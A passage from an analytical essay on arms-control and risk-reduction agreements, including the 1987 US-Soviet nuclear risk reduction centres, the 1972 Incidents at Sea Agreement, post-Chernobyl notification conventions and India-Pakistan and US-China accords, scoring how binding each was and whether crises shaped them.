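Each government promised to open a centre in its own capital, under its own control, and to link the two by satellite. The centres exchanged faxes under language and encryption rules much like the hotline's, but used floppy disks instead of tapes. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Soviet one was in the Ministry of Defence. Both began work on 1 April 1988.

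When the 1987 agreement was signed, the centres had only two kinds of notice to carry, those of missile launches under Article 4 of the 1971 agreement and those of launches over the high seas under a 1972 agreement on naval incidents. Both governments already had to give these notices, so the 1987 agreement changed how they were sent without requiring either side to tell the other anything more. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord* reported that the centres would also announce large bomber exercises and other manoeuvres, but the agreement does not require this.

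| Idea put forward for the centres | What the 1987 agreement provides |
|---|---|
| A constant watch for events that could lead to nuclear incidents | A link for sending notices, with no role in managing crises |
| Discussion of nuclear doctrines, forces and activities | A meeting at least once a year about how the centres are working |
| Contact during an incident of nuclear terrorism | No duty, though either side may send extra messages as a sign of goodwill |
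| Americans and Soviets working side by side in each centre | Each government staffs its own centre |
| Notice of military exercises | Notice of missile launches only |

Sources disagree about who narrowed the plan. After the signing, several American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had cut the proposal down to reduce Congress's influence over arms negotiations. The writings Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite for this suspicion include "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk", an article by Barry Blechman, who had belonged to the senators' working group.

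CIA reports on the talks support a different account. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the reports show that the American delegation proposed "various roles" for the centres, including notice of military exercises, and that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. The reports were written at the time, so they are better evidence than later suspicion, although they come from a branch of the government under suspicion. They also cover only part of the disagreement. The Americans could have raised military exercises at the Geneva talks after deciding at home not to raise nuclear doctrine, in which case each side excluded a topic.

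The Los Angeles Times reported that the United States and the Soviet Union had explored joint staffing and found it impractical, because the centres would contain sensitive equipment such as military communications. By then some advocates of joint staffing had given up the idea. Blechman and Krepon (1986), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, recommended separate national staffs, with visits by escorted officers from the other side's embassy. They wanted the centres to start as clearing houses for information and thought it unwise to use them for settling disputes. They also listed dangers, including disinformation and the loss of American secrets, which they believed professional staff could manage.

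Their version was still much broader than the agreement. They wanted foreign and defence ministers to meet every year to set the centres' agenda, whereas the agreement's annual meeting was about fax equipment. They also expected the staffs eventually to plan together for nuclear terrorism.

### Closing the gaps on missile launches

A 1988 agreement closed the gaps in Article 4. Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) reprints it with a note on its history. The 1972 agreement on naval incidents had covered launches into international waters, but it required only general warnings to ships and aircraft, and the warnings did not have to identify the hazard. SALT II would have required notice of some further launches, but it left out missiles fired from submarines and never came into force.

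In 1982 Reagan proposed requiring notice of every long-range missile launch, and negotiators wrote the idea into the draft of START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. In May 1988, with START still years from completion, the United States suggested signing this part separately, and the two governments did so on 31 May. As with the accidents agreement, the two sides agreed on a modest measure once Washington took it out of a larger treaty, and there is again no mention of a crisis in the published history.

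Each side now had to announce the date, launch area and impact area of a missile launch at least 24 hours ahead. It could decide how large an impact area to declare. For a launch from a submarine, it needed to name only the quarter of the ocean, or the sea or bay, from which the missile would come, so a navy could comply without giving away where its submarines were.

### Who used the centres, and for what?

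In its first year the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union. By its tenth anniversary it had handled 15,000 notifications under nearly 20 agreements. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, led to more than 25,000 notifications. The centre also began handling notifications about conventional forces, chemical weapons and, from 2013, cyber incidents. By 2023 it had more than 50 partners besides Russia. These figures come from Zhukov and Rose Gottemoeller, who was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she knows the system well and has reason to view it favourably.

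Most of the centres' messages were sent under other agreements. In 2022 the American centre sent 1,182 notifications under New START and received 891. It recorded only 12 "service and miscellaneous" messages, the category that would presumably include an unscheduled warning. Parties to treaties limiting weapons needed a reliable way to report where the weapons were, and the centres provided one. A high message count therefore reflects how much reporting those treaties required, and is little guide to how many misunderstandings the centres prevented.

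The best-known unscheduled message was sent on 11 September 2001, when the United States put its forces on high alert after the attacks on New York and Washington. The Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down, so the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the centre to tell Moscow about the alert. The message read, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

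Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a 1995 incident in which Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket. They had notified the Russian Foreign Ministry in advance, but for reasons still unknown the notice never reached the Ministry of Defence or the crews watching for missiles. When the warning system detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. For several minutes he and his commanders considered whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike.

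Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that Norway's notice would have reached the right people if it had gone through the Russian risk reduction centre. That is a reasonable guess, since the centre was inside the ministry that needed the information. But the notice reached Moscow and failed as it passed between ministries there, and a message to the centre would still have had to travel on to the warning crews. The 1971 agreement did not help either, since Norway was not a party and Article 4 therefore did not apply to its rocket. Article 3 fits the Russian alarm almost exactly, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov do not mention any Russian message to Washington about it.

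The 2001 message shows that the channel could carry an urgent explanation when another link had failed. It is unclear whether the explanation prevented anything, because Russia might have drawn the same conclusion from the television news. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centres are the reason no accidental escalation has occurred. They suggest measuring how quickly a message gets translated and passed to the right agency, which researchers could test. Russian records of who read the 2001 message, and what they had thought beforehand, would be even more useful.

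### Scores

| Question | 1971 accidents agreement | 1987 centres | 1988 launch notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits a capability? | No | No | No |
| Requires inspection? | No | No | No |
| Discloses secrets? | Yes, but only in an emergency | No | No |
| Costs much? | No | No | No |
| Binds against exit? | No | Yes: 12 months' notice | Yes: 12 months' notice |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 1971 agreement gets a yes for disclosure because Article 3 could oblige a government to admit a weakness in its warning system. A stricter scorer could answer no, because the government itself judges whether the duty applies, and the total would then be 0. The scores on exit are a little perverse. The later agreements get a point for letting a party leave after a year, while the 1971 agreement gets none because it has no such clause, although a government might find it harder to justify leaving an agreement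 meant to last indefinitely.

The hotline, which came out of a crisis, scored 0, and the three later agreements are hardly deeper. Two of them have no known link to a crisis, so they belong in the comparison group. So far, that group gives little reason to think that the crisis made the hotline shallower than it would otherwise have been.

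## What followed collisions at sea, a downed airliner and Chernobyl?

The hotline, the accidents agreement and the risk reduction centres all dealt with the danger of nuclear war. In the same decades the superpowers also reached agreements after warships collided, an airliner strayed off course and a reactor exploded. These agreements created a code of conduct for warships, a telephone line for air traffic controllers and a duty to report reactor accidents. None of them limited either side's forces, although these dangers had already done damage or killed people and so might have pushed governments further than the fear of an accidental missile launch did.

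### Collisions between warships

In July 1960 an American submarine launched a ballistic missile from under water, and the Soviet Union responded by rebuilding its navy. The Soviets began with spy ships disguised as trawlers, according to *Incidents at Sea* (McKinney, 2019), a review of the naval historian David Winkler's history of the subject. The trawlers manoeuvred aggressively around American aircraft carriers, partly to harass them and partly to observe them. Some crashed, but they carried no weapons, so a crash was unlikely to start a battle. Soviet warships joined in during the second half of the 1960s.

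Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan as it tried to keep them away from a carrier operating aircraft. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of another carrier, the Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) dates both events to May 1968 and treats them as the climax of a decade of incidents that led to talks. But Washington had already proposed the talks, in March according to FAS or in April according to *Cold War at sea*, Winkler's doctoral dissertation, so the bomber's crash came too late to prompt the proposal. The Walker collision probably came before the proposal, because McKinney dates the Sea of Japan clashes to 1967.

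Moscow did not accept until November 1970. McKinney thinks Soviet officials feared that their young, inexperienced officers might rashly start a confrontation between the superpowers. Pedrozo adds that the agreement raised the Soviet navy's prestige in a country that others saw as a land power, because it gave the navy a relationship with its American counterpart that the Soviet army lacked.

Naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions and avoided political publicity, according to William D. Smith's *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. President Nixon's planned visit to Moscow gave them a deadline. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov and the US Navy secretary, John Warner, who later promoted the risk reduction centres as a senator, signed the agreement there on 25 May 1972. The collisions had led Washington to propose talks, but reaching an agreement took four more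 years, a change of mind in Moscow and a summit.

### What the agreement covers

The agreement requires captains to obey the international rules for avoiding collisions and to stay well clear of the other side's ships. A ship may follow another to watch it but must not endanger or "embarrass" it. Nobody may hinder a carrier that is launching or recovering aircraft, launch objects towards the other side's ships, stage mock attacks on them or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution, and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

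Ships within sight of each other must use recognised international signals. In the first year, the two navies added their own signalling system, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of any dangerous activity it plans on the high seas. Naval attachés rather than diplomats pass on complaints, and delegations from the two navies meet every year to review them. The first meeting led to a 1973 protocol that extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships.

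Some of the agreement's rules were ordinary seamanship. In October 1972 governments adopted a worldwide convention on avoiding collisions, which took effect in 1977, so both navies would soon have had to follow many of the same rules anyway. The agreement went further by banning mock attacks and requiring the navies to account to each other for their conduct once a year.

### What the agreement left out

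The Soviet side wanted a fixed minimum distance for encounters between ships and aircraft. The US Navy refused, and Moscow gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question, according to an article by the historian Moss for the U.S. Naval Institute. The question was still open 45 years later, in 2016, when a Russian admiral complained that the agreement did not specify "the distance of approach". Moss favours fixed distances because radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure, and ships and aircraft no longer need to be close to each other to collect intelligence.

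Declassified papers suggest why Washington was cautious. Before the talks, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study of the American options, including their military and intelligence aspects. At the first session, the Soviet delegates wanted to discuss encounters between aircraft, which Warner had no instructions to cover, and the two sides agreed to leave the subject for a second session. In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, Helmut Sonnenfeldt (1971), a member of Henry Kissinger's staff, then advised that any American position for that session would have to "adequately protect our operational and intelligence interests". A minimum distance would probably have threatened those interests, since American crews also watched Soviet ships from close by, which a duty to be cautious still allowed.

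According to Smith, the agreement also has no rules for encounters between submerged submarines because the United States insisted on leaving them out. Two navies could hardly promise to keep their submarines apart without telling each other where they were, and submarines are useful because they are hard to find. The agreement does require surface ships to signal when they are exercising with submarines.

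The agreement's rules apply on the high seas, so they did not settle how ships should behave in waters that a state claimed as its own. In February 1988 two American warships sailed close to the Crimean coast to assert a right of passage, and Soviet warships rammed both. At that summer's review meeting, the American admiral agreed with his Soviet counterpart that such operations were needlessly provocative, and he recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989 Moscow acknowledged the right of passage. In return, without a written commitment, Washington stopped demonstrating it so provocatively.

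### Did the number of incidents fall?

Pedrozo, citing an essay by the retired American admiral Eric McVadon, writes that the number of incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40 two years after the agreement took effect. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) also reports a substantial drop over the first decade. In 1985 John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, said the frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

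These accounts agree that incidents became less frequent but differ on how much. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, another review of Winkler's book, reports that he lists a total of more than 300 Soviet, Russian and Chinese incidents since 1972. At 40 a year, Soviet incidents alone would have reached 300 in less than eight years. Either the number kept falling steeply, or McVadon and Winkler were counting different things. For example, a historian's list may omit close passes that captains reported to their superiors.

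The agreement may not explain all of the fall in incidents. According to Moss, Winkler blames the incidents of the 1960s partly on the Vietnam War, which brought American and Soviet ships close together, and American forces were leaving Vietnam when the agreement was signed. Winkler's dissertation describes several quiet years, followed by more contact once American policy and strategy changed. Incidents per encounter would therefore be a fairer measure than incidents per year. The record is also largely American. McKinney notes that Winkler spoke or wrote to nearly every important American participant but used almost no Russian sources, so it is hard to know whether Soviet captains thought American behaviour had improved.

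The annual meetings provide better evidence that the agreement changed behaviour, because complaints led to specific changes. Lehman said in 1983 that when a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviet side complained about how American fighters joined up with its bombers near American exercises, and the Americans changed their procedures. Both accounts come from one American official, but he had no obvious reason to invent a concession by his own side.

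The meetings also continued when relations were bad. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes 1980, the year they were most in doubt. In April, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of eight incidents around the Harlan County, a US ship observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviet Union could then call the agreement breached and demand to renegotiate it, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went but refused the usual excursions outside the capital, and their Soviet hosts, a little hurt, pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

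Other NATO governments evidently saw little risk in the idea. Twelve members, including the United States, signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports that American and Russian naval delegations were still holding their consultations in May 2021.

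### The Korean airliner

Soviet fighters shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 on 1 September 1983, killing all 269 people on board. It was flying from New York to Seoul by way of Alaska. Shortly after leaving Anchorage, the crew switched on an autopilot, which held a constant heading until the attack. *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites a 1993 investigation by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, for this account. When the airliner was 200 miles off the Alaskan coast, it was 100 miles from its planned route.

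The United States first responded with a punishment. On 15 September Reagan ordered the aviation authorities to revoke the right of Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, to fly to the United States, according to Russian Life's *The Dangers of Cold War Air Travel* (2013). The order had little effect on Moscow because Washington had already suspended Soviet landing rights in 1981 over martial law in Poland. The two navies kept talking. When Soviet ships harassed the American recovery operation at the crash site, the United States invoked the Incidents at Sea Agreement, Winkler writes. His dissertation describes the agreement as the only direct contact between the two militaries as relations worsened.

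Two years after the attack, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan agreed on a safety arrangement for the North Pacific. The *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Air Traffic Control* (1986) took effect on 8 October 1985, and a separate agreement among the air traffic control centres set out how to apply it. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported that the three governments wanted to avoid a similar incident. In July 1986, The Press' *Airline hot line* (1986) reported that a hot line between Tokyo and Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, would open on 15 August. It would join an existing line between Tokyo and Anchorage.

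Such a line could have helped in 1983. The airliner crossed the Kamchatka peninsula well before the attack, so there was time to ask Tokyo whether a civilian flight was missing from its route. But Soviet air defence commanders would have had to suspect that they were following an airliner and get civilian controllers to make the call. Norway's 1995 warning about its research rocket similarly reached Moscow but not the officers who needed it.

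The other response was a change to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. In May 1984, eight months after the attack, ICAO's member states adopted Article 3 *bis*. It bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and requires a state that intercepts one not to endanger the people on board. States may still order an intruding aircraft to land, and they keep their rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence. The amendment needed ratification by about two-thirds of the members and did not take effect until October 1998.

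Article 3 *bis* required little change of policy, because no government openly claimed a right to shoot down airliners carrying passengers. Moscow had defended the 1983 attack by saying that the aircraft was on a spying mission. The article gives states no way to check such a suspicion while the aircraft is in the air, so the telephone line was the more practical response to that problem.

### Chernobyl and the duty to report

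A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout. On 5 May the leaders of seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. On 14 May Gorbachev proposed a system of prompt warning in a televised speech. This was a clear change of position for a government that had delayed announcing the accident, and the accident led directly to both proposals.

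On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The notification convention took effect on 27 October because it needed the consent of only three states, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

The drafters could work fast because, as in other cases, a proposal existed before the crisis. The IAEA had published guidelines on emergency assistance between countries in 1984, and on which accidents to report and what information to exchange in 1985. Neither set was binding, so the government experts who met in Vienna in July 1986 had to turn existing advice into obligations. They finished both drafts in about four weeks.

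The notification convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state that had the accident must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where, and then supply details such as the probable cause and the weather. As with the 1971 accidents agreement, that state first judges whether the accident is serious enough to report. The convention allows parties to reject binding settlement of disputes, and North Korea did so when it signed.

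The assistance convention requires even less. A country may ask for help, and any party it asks must promptly say whether it can give any and on what terms. No party has to send anything, and the country that asked normally directs the work on its own territory.

### Accidents with nuclear weapons

According to a United Nations listing, the notification convention covers fuel plants, radioactive waste, radioactive power sources in space and any nuclear reactor "wherever located", a phrase broad enough to include a submarine's. It does not cover nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states may report other nuclear accidents but do not have to.

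The five nuclear powers of the time offered to use that option. In a November 1986 note, China's Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986) confirmed that China would report, "on a voluntary basis", other accidents that might spread radiation across borders. The note does not mention weapons. Egypt tried to give these offers more weight. When it ratified the convention, it declared that it interpreted the provisions on scope in light of the five governments' statements, according to an IAEA list of declarations. This was Egypt's own interpretation and placed no duty on the five.

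This left a gap between the two agreements on accidents. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over Spain, and two of its bombs scattered plutonium around the village of Palomares. Neither agreement would have required the United States to tell Spain about such an accident, because Spain was not a party to the 1971 agreement and the 1986 convention made reports of weapons accidents voluntary. The five powers accepted a binding duty to report reactor accidents but kept the right to decide what to disclose about their weapons.

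### Eight years for reactor safety

Rules on how to run reactors took far longer. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, just over eight years after Chernobyl, and it took effect in 1996. Its preamble, reproduced online in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety "rests with the State having jurisdiction over a nuclear installation". It covers civilian power stations on land. Its parties report on their own plants and review one another's reports, but the convention gives the IAEA no right to inspect.

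The Convention on Nuclear Safety could cost a government more than the two conventions of 1986. It asks parties to upgrade unsafe plants or, if they cannot, to plan to close them, although they may take their energy needs into account in deciding when. Reporting an accident causes some embarrassment, but Chernobyl had shown that a large release would become known anyway. The safety convention took much longer to agree than the notification convention, although both concerned the same danger and went through the same agency. The delay was probably due to concerns about cost and control over domestic industry.

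### Scores

| Question | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Article 3 *bis*, 1984 | Air traffic memorandum, 1985 | Early notification, 1986 | Assistance, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits a capability? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Requires inspection? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Discloses secrets? | No | No | No | Yes, but only after an accident | No |
| Costs much? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Binds against exit? | Yes: six months' notice | Yes: a year's notice | Uncertain | Yes: a year's notice | Yes: a year's notice |
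| Score | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 1 |

The notification convention counts as a yes on disclosure for the same reason as the 1971 agreement: a government must admit a failure it might prefer to hide. The Incidents at Sea Agreement changed what ships and pilots could do, but it counts as a no on capability because harassment was more a habit than something either navy relied on. A fixed distance or a rule for submerged submarines might have made it a yes, but the United States kept both out.

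In all these cases the danger threatened people on both sides, and specialists could discuss it through the two navies, the air traffic authorities or the IAEA. That helped them agree, and it also kept the size of anyone's forces out of the talks. The two navies could discuss dangerous flying for years, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, because neither delegation had the authority to bargain over ships.

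The 1971 accidents agreement and the 1988 agreement on missile launches had no known link to a crisis, and each scores 1. The agreements that followed the collisions, the downed airliner and Chernobyl score at least as high, except for the air traffic memorandum, which may score 0. On this evidence, a shock did not generally make agreements shallower than they would have been in calmer years. It could make them faster, as in 1986, when governments took five months to turn voluntary guidelines into two conventions.

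## Does the pattern hold for India and Pakistan and for China and the United States?

Washington and Moscow negotiated with each other for decades, and their habits may not carry over to other rivals. India and Pakistan have fought over their disputed border more than once since both acquired nuclear weapons. China and the United States have never agreed on whether American ships and aircraft may watch China from just outside its territorial waters. The accords these two pairs signed are as narrow as the Cold War ones, but most of their crises ended without one.

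### Brasstacks and the pledge on nuclear sites

In the winter of 1986–87 the Indian army held an enormous exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border. Pakistan feared an attack and moved its own troops. The Los Angeles Times' *India, Pakistan to Cut Forces on Border* reported the accord that ended the crisis in February 1987. The two sides agreed to withdraw from the corridor between the Ravi and Chenab rivers within 15 days, remove mines, close temporary airfields and lower the readiness of their navies. This crisis-born accord mostly reversed what the two militaries had just done.

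On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan signed a more lasting agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites, which their leaders had promised before Brasstacks. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) shows that the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and the Pakistani president, Zia-ul-Haq, made the promise at a press conference on 17 December 1985, a year before the exercise. By the end of 1986 their officials had agreed on nearly the whole text. These dates don't fit the claim in Indian Defense News' *India, Pakistan Exchange List of Nuclear Installations* (2026) that fears raised by the exercise prompted the negotiations.

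The shock behind the agreement was probably Israel's bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, in June 1981. Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, trace Pakistan's interest in an agreement to that attack. In 1984 Pakistan reportedly received intelligence of a joint Indian and Israeli plan to strike its nuclear facilities at Kahuta. Akhtar and Neog think that Brasstacks may have added momentum to the talks. The agreement was therefore linked to a shock, but it was delayed because it also had to wait for Gandhi and then for a summit with a new Pakistani prime minister, Benazir Bhutto.

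The agreement has three short articles. Neither side may take any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear sites, and each must send the other the latitude and longitude of its sites every 1 January. Pakistan also wanted a clause on regular contacts to help carry out the agreement. India refused because it suspected that Pakistan would use the contacts to introduce inspections, and Pakistan gave way.

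Mehmood examined the 1999 lists, the only ones in public, and found coordinates without seconds, although NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* describes the lists as giving precise locations. He estimates that this and other deliberate vagueness place a site somewhere in a circle with a radius of three to six kilometres, an area of up to about 113 square kilometres. Each government also decides which sites to list, and in Mehmood's reading it can leave out a secret one without breaking the agreement.

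India and Pakistan both resisted a broader agreement. The Reagan administration encouraged the talks and, according to a 1986 American document that Mehmood quotes, hoped to add an agreement not to make, test or transfer nuclear weapons. The two governments left that out, and both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

In 1994 and again in 1998, India proposed extending the two countries' ban on attacking each other's nuclear facilities to cover cities and economic targets. Pakistan relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation to offset India's much stronger conventional forces, so the extension would have weakened its deterrent. In 1994 it replied that India should also move troops, long-range aircraft and missiles away from Pakistani cities, which would have weakened India's conventional advantage. Neither country accepted the other's terms.

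### Notice of exercises, missile tests and accidents

In 1990, during another crisis over Kashmir, India and Pakistan agreed to restore a hotline between their directors general of military operations. On 6 April 1991 they signed accords on giving notice of military exercises near the border and on preventing airspace violations. The airspace accord makes modest demands. Under the text in PA-X, a database of peace agreements, a country planning a survey or rescue flight close to the border must tell the other side the type of aircraft, its height and the days of the flight, but does not need permission.

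The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) attributes the 1991 accord on military exercises to a series of crises over manoeuvres and troop movements. Mehmood says both 1991 accords resulted from the dialogue that began with the 1988 agreement. The explanations are compatible, because the crises could have led the two governments to discuss exercises at meetings already taking place as part of the dialogue.

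A crisis can delay a narrow accord as well as cause one. The nuclear tests of May 1998 led to a second group of accords, most of them years later. In February 1999 the two prime ministers met at Lahore, and their governments signed a memorandum on reducing nuclear risks. Within months their armies were fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir, and in 2001–02 they massed along the border. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) finds that these two crises prolonged a stalemate in the nuclear talks, which resumed only in 2004. The talks then produced a hotline between foreign secretaries in 2004, an agreement on missile tests in 2005 and one on nuclear accidents in 2007.

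The 2005 *Agreement on Pre-notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles* (PA-X) requires India and Pakistan to announce a test at least three days before the start of a five-day launch window and to keep the planned impact area at least 70 kilometres from the border. The agreement covers only ballistic missiles. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, pointed out that it did not apply to two air-defence missiles that India tested around the time of the signing. The Stimson Center's study of nuclear risk reduction records that India failed to announce a test of a submarine-launched missile.

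The 2007 agreement closely resembles the American–Soviet accidents agreement of 1971. The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, likewise requires each side to maintain its safeguards only "as it deems necessary". Each must immediately report a nuclear weapons accident that could spread fallout across the border or start a nuclear war. The agreement is easier to abandon than the 1971 one because it lasts five years at a time and continues only if both governments agree. They extended it in 2012 and 2017.

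By Mehmood's count, India and Pakistan have made more agreements on military behaviour since the end of the Cold War than any other pair of Asian adversaries. None of the agreements includes any means of verification.

### A stray missile and four days of fighting

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which landed near the Pakistani city of Mian Channu and killed no one. India blamed a "technical malfunction" during maintenance (Kimball 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). Pakistani officials complained that India had said nothing for more than 24 hours.

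India never used the military line, one of several lines of communication available, according to media reports cited in South Asian Voices' *The Luck Factor Preventing Nuclear War in South Asia*. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, argues that this silence broke the 1991 airspace agreement, which it reads as requiring a prompt report of any accidental violation. The two later agreements did not clearly apply. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles. The 2007 agreement covers accidents involving nuclear weapons, and India could say that it did not apply to the launch because India treats the BrahMos as a conventional weapon.

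No new agreement followed. The obvious candidate was to extend the notice of tests to cruise missiles, but India had little interest, according to the Stimson Center's article on missile agreements. Pakistan stayed calm, so the accident never became a crisis, and India could treat it as a domestic matter by dismissing the officers involved. By signing an agreement, India would have conceded Pakistan's criticisms and suggested that its cruise missiles carried nuclear weapons. Notice of tests also would not have prevented a maintenance accident, although it might have made Pakistan better prepared for a stray missile.

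The fighting of May 2025 was much more dangerous. India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and the two countries exchanged missiles and drones for four days. The hotline between the military operations chiefs worked this time, and they used it to arrange a ceasefire on 10 May. But no new accord on military conduct is known to have followed, and trade remained suspended into 2026. The crisis also damaged an older agreement. After the killings, India suspended its part in the 1960 treaty on sharing the Indus rivers.

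The 1988 agreement survived a possible accident. In August 2026, India's former defence chief, General Anil Chauhan, said that an Indian munition might have hit Kirana Hills, a site with links to Pakistan's nuclear programme (The Week, *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?*, 2026). The munition had been searching for radars near the Sargodha air base and may have come down at Kirana Hills after finding none. If his account is right, India did not break its promise, which forbids only actions "aimed at" causing damage. Mehmood had presumed that both militaries program the listed coordinates into their weapons as places to avoid. That is hard to do with a weapon that circles until it finds a radar and comes down somewhere if it doesn't. The two governments still exchanged their lists on 1 January 2026, for the 35th year in a row.

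### A collision and several quiet telephones

China and the United States began with consultations. In October 1994 aircraft from the American carrier Kitty Hawk tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea, and Chinese fighters flew out to meet them. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, and the United States sent two carrier groups. American officials had the Soviet–American Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model, but the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 provided only for annual meetings and working groups, with no rules for how ships or aircraft should behave.

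On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The American aircraft made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, could not at first reach the Chinese officers he knew. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, said that in difficult moments it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone. The two governments settled the matter through diplomats and held a special meeting under the 1998 agreement that September, but they signed no new agreement.

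Beijing had been slow to answer before. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin. Jiang did not speak to him for several days, although the two governments had recently set up a presidential hotline. The defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008, but no crisis prompted it. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese ministry declined, saying that Washington had used force and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

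In 2022 an Indian official did not call Pakistan, a mistake that a better procedure for accidents could have corrected. In 2023 a Chinese minister deliberately refused a call from the United States, and a more reliable line would not have changed that choice.

### Why Beijing distrusts the lines

China objects mainly to the patrols themselves. American aircraft and ships regularly collect intelligence within 200 nautical miles of China's coast. Washington says international law allows this, while Beijing says it threatens China's security and should stop. Rules for safe encounters would make the patrols less risky and, in Beijing's view, more acceptable. Chinese critics have compared such rules to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. In June 2023 the defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft not to come close to China.

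This argument is serious because a small risk of collision is one of the few ways China can put pressure on the patrols without starting a fight. It also explains why the Soviet model worked poorly with China. The Soviet navy followed American carriers across the world, so both sides wanted to protect the forces they sent to watch each other. China gained less from rules because the encounters mostly happened near its coast. The argument is weaker for communication lines that have nothing to do with patrols, such as the AI incident channel of 2026.

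China also refuses to talk as a form of punishment. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled the meetings under the 1998 agreement. Another possible reason is that Chinese officers have to wait for party leaders to settle on a position before they speak to foreigners. There is distrust on the American side too. Pedrozo, the naval lawyer who recounted the history of the Soviet agreement, opposed offering Beijing an equivalent.

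China did accept some rules, though none of the texts is legally binding. In April 2014 it joined 20 other countries in a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. That November Beijing and Washington announced two memoranda, one on giving notice of major military activities and one on behaviour when their ships met. A 2015 annex extended the second to aircraft and discouraged rude language and gestures by crews. President Xi Jinping had proposed the two arrangements in June 2013, six months before a Chinese ship nearly collided with the American cruiser Cowpens, so the near miss cannot have started the process.

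In November 2023, after the balloon incident, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to resume high-level military contacts and the consultations under the 1998 agreement, but they added no limits on surveillance.

### Counting the crises that led nowhere

None of the main accords limits a capability, requires inspection or costs much, so only the other two questions distinguish them.

| Agreement | Link to a crisis | Discloses secrets? | Binds against exit? | Score |
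|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan troop withdrawal, 1987 | Direct | No | No | 0 |
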